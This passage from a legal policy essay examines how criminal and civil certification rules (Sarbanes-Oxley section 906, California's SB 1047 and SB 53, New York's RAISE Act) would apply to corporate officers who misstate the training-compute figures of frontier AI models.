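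Prosecutors have seldom used section 906 since. One likely reason is that they must prove the officer knew the accounts were false, and that proof would usually also support a securities fraud charge, which carries similar penalties. The certificate then adds little to the case except a signature and a date. Its main effect may be on what officers do before they sign, which is hard to measure from prosecutions.

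The certificate might matter more for compute. A developer can hide a model from a regulator without cheating any investor, so prosecutors may have no fraud charge to bring and would then have to rely on the certificate offence or section 1001.

### How AI laws have drawn the line

California came close to making AI developers' officers certify compliance under penalty of perjury. The July version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify each year that the developer had complied with the bill's safety requirements. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million.

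The certificate was about safety measures and didn't have to include a compute figure, but one of its requirements would suit compute well. The officer had to describe how they had verified compliance, including the materials they reviewed, the tests behind the certificate, and any outsiders they relied on. The reader of an estimate normally has to assume that the officer had a proper basis for it. Under this clause, the officer would have had to state that basis, so a false description of it would have been easier to prove.

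Opponents focused on the word "perjury". The industry group Chamber of Progress, in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, warned that the threat would drive developers out of the state, and noted that perjury carries up to four years in prison in California. The start-up investor Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied that good-faith mistakes and incorrect predictions aren't perjury. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) supports Wiener on the law. A California prosecutor has to prove that the person willfully stated as true something they knew was false.

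Hyperdimensional's *California Senate Passes SB 1047* raised a more careful objection, asking what lying to the government would mean when an officer has to certify something as uncertain as whether people can misuse a model. This objection has some force for safety predictions but much less for compute, because the true count is fixed by the time an officer certifies a finished run, even if the officer is unsure of it.

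Wiener removed the perjury penalty from SB 1047 in August 2024. Calvin describes the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill. "Certifications" became "statements of compliance", and the bill no longer created any criminal liability. Calvin presents the amendments as a response to concerns from industry, academics and open-source developers, but gives no separate reason for dropping perjury. Brookings thought the change might make little difference, because prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even more rarely, but it also reported a fear that an ambitious prosecutor might use the charge against a developer for political reasons. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

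California's next attempt became law with civil penalties only. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their frontier models' catastrophic risks or how they manage those risks. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators added this exception by amendment and also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. The maximum is now $1 million per violation.

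The exception applies only if the developer honestly believed its statement and had a reasonable basis for believing it. A developer with an honest but unreasonable belief could still be fined. This is stricter than a criminal standard based on knowledge.

The good-faith exception probably wouldn't cover a wrong compute figure, because such a figure isn't obviously a statement about catastrophic risk. The error is more likely to lead the developer to conclude wrongly that SB 53 doesn't apply to its model and never publish the required report. Failing to publish is a separate violation, which the exception doesn't mention. The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, so a court could be lenient with an honest miscount, but the text doesn't require leniency.

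SB 53 may also make it harder for executives to deny that they knew about a problem. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for reports of dangers and violations, and must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. (An officer accused of wrongdoing doesn't have to receive the report about it.) But the channel is for employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who only measures utilization might not qualify.

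New York's original RAISE Act barred developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements in documents produced under the Act, according to a summary in the National Law Review. The current wording, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops "knowingly" and exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. It nearly matches California's wording. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026.

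The new wording is stricter on carelessness than the original, even though it adds an explicit exception for developers. Under the original text, the state would have had to show that the developer knew its statement was false. Now the exception protects an honest developer only if it was also reasonable. The Act doesn't specify who has to prove this, and the exception doesn't cover false information in a developer's registration.

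### One understatement with four causes

Suppose the true count for a model is 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and an officer certifies 9.0 × 10^25. The figure is 25 per cent too low, well outside a 5 per cent tolerance, and it puts the model on the wrong side of the 10^26 limit. The error would be material under almost any test. Whether anyone has committed a crime depends on how it happened:

| Cause | Was the certificate false? | Likely criminal result | Would a good-faith exception like California's apply? |
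|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty log recorded 30 per cent utilization instead of 40 | Yes | No crime | Yes, if the company had tested the log sensibly |
| The developer left out recomputation under an unclear rule | Perhaps not | Probably no crime | Probably, if it disclosed the choice |
| The officer ignored a warning that utilization was 40 per cent | Yes | Depends on what the officer read and believed | Probably not |
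| Someone relabelled a quarter of the chip-hours as hardware failure | Yes | A crime by whoever did it knowingly | No |

An officer who certifies a wrong figure from a faulty log, with no reason to doubt it, has not lied. The developer would still have to correct the figure and take on the duties for a model over the limit. If the log had failed its last three calibration tests, the company's reliance on it would look unreasonable, and a civil penalty would make sense. Certifying the figure would be a crime only if the officer knew it was wrong or had deliberately avoided finding out.

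California's and New York's laws don't say whether recomputed operations count. Repeating the whole forward pass adds a third to the count, so leaving it out turns 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP into 9.0 × 10^25. An officer who writes that the figure excludes 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP of recomputation has given the regulator everything it needs to reach its own view. That statement would be hard to call a lie, even if a court later decided that recomputation counts. An officer who leaves out the recomputation without saying so is in a weaker position, particularly if the company's own lawyers had advised that it should count. *Whiteside* might still prevent a conviction, but the advice would be damaging in a civil case.

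Suppose an engineer emailed the officer a week before the signing to say that a new test showed 40 per cent utilization. If the officer read the email, believed it and signed anyway, that is knowledge. If the officer thought the engineer was probably right and cancelled their meeting about it to avoid hearing more, that is deliberate ignorance. If the email sat unread among several hundred others, the officer was at most careless. If the officer asked a second engineer, who wrongly said the test was faulty, that is a reasonable inquiry that produced a wrong answer. The false figure and the email on the server are the same in all four cases, so prosecutors would need evidence of what the officer did after the email arrived.

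If the officer ordered the relabelling of hours, prosecutors could charge the officer over the false certificate and the false statement. They could also use another part of Sarbanes–Oxley, which sets a prison term of up to 20 years for falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation or other agency business. That offence doesn't depend on the size of the change, so relabelling 1 per cent of the hours could be enough. If a manager relabelled the hours alone to protect a release date, the officer would be innocent and the manager could face the charges.

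### Liars and honest estimators

One argument against tolerances is that they protect dishonest officers. If a certificate promises only that a figure is accurate to within 5 per cent, an officer who knows that a model is slightly over the limit could certify a figure slightly under it, and the certificate would be literally true.

A requirement to certify the company's best estimate removes that defence, because an internal spreadsheet with a higher total would prove the certificate false. Prosecutors would need evidence like that spreadsheet whether or not the rule has a tolerance, because they have to prove what the officer knew.

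A tolerance does allow a subtler kind of dishonesty. If utilization could plausibly be anywhere from 38 to 42 per cent, a developer can choose 38 every time and may never record a higher number. The certifying officer might even come to believe the lower one. Criminal law deals badly with this kind of bias, and a wide tolerance such as the EU's 30 per cent allows a lot of it. Setting the estimation method before training would do more to prevent it than a longer prison sentence.

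Strict rules could punish people for honest estimates, but sections 906 and 1001 don't, because both require knowledge. Some other US offences don't require it. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats in a company warehouse. He had delegated the cleaning to others, but prosecutors only had to prove that he held a responsible position with the power to prevent or correct the violation, not that he intended it.

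A rule like that would work poorly for compute because even a careful officer can't remove all the measurement error from an estimate, whereas a company president can order a warehouse cleaned. With a typical error of 3.2 per cent, about one in seventeen honestly reported figures would be more than 5 per cent too low. An officer who signed ten certificates with independent errors would have about a 46 per cent chance of committing at least one offence.

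Even when the law protects honest mistakes, officers may not trust that protection. Lengerich, writing about SB 1047, argued that fear of perjury would give companies a reason not to collect evidence about their models' risks. A comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* similarly argues that civil liability may make it safest for companies to say nothing about catastrophic risk. Neither offers data, but the incentive is plausible. An officer worried about prosecution might certify a compute range too wide to be useful, or discourage a second measurement that could contradict the first.

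The worry that officers will avoid creating evidence is more serious than the risk of jailing honest people. A weaker criminal standard wouldn't remove it, since civil fines create the same incentive. Requiring logs and a second calculation would largely remove it, because officers could no longer choose whether the evidence existed. These requirements would also protect honest officers, who could show what the records contained on the day they signed.
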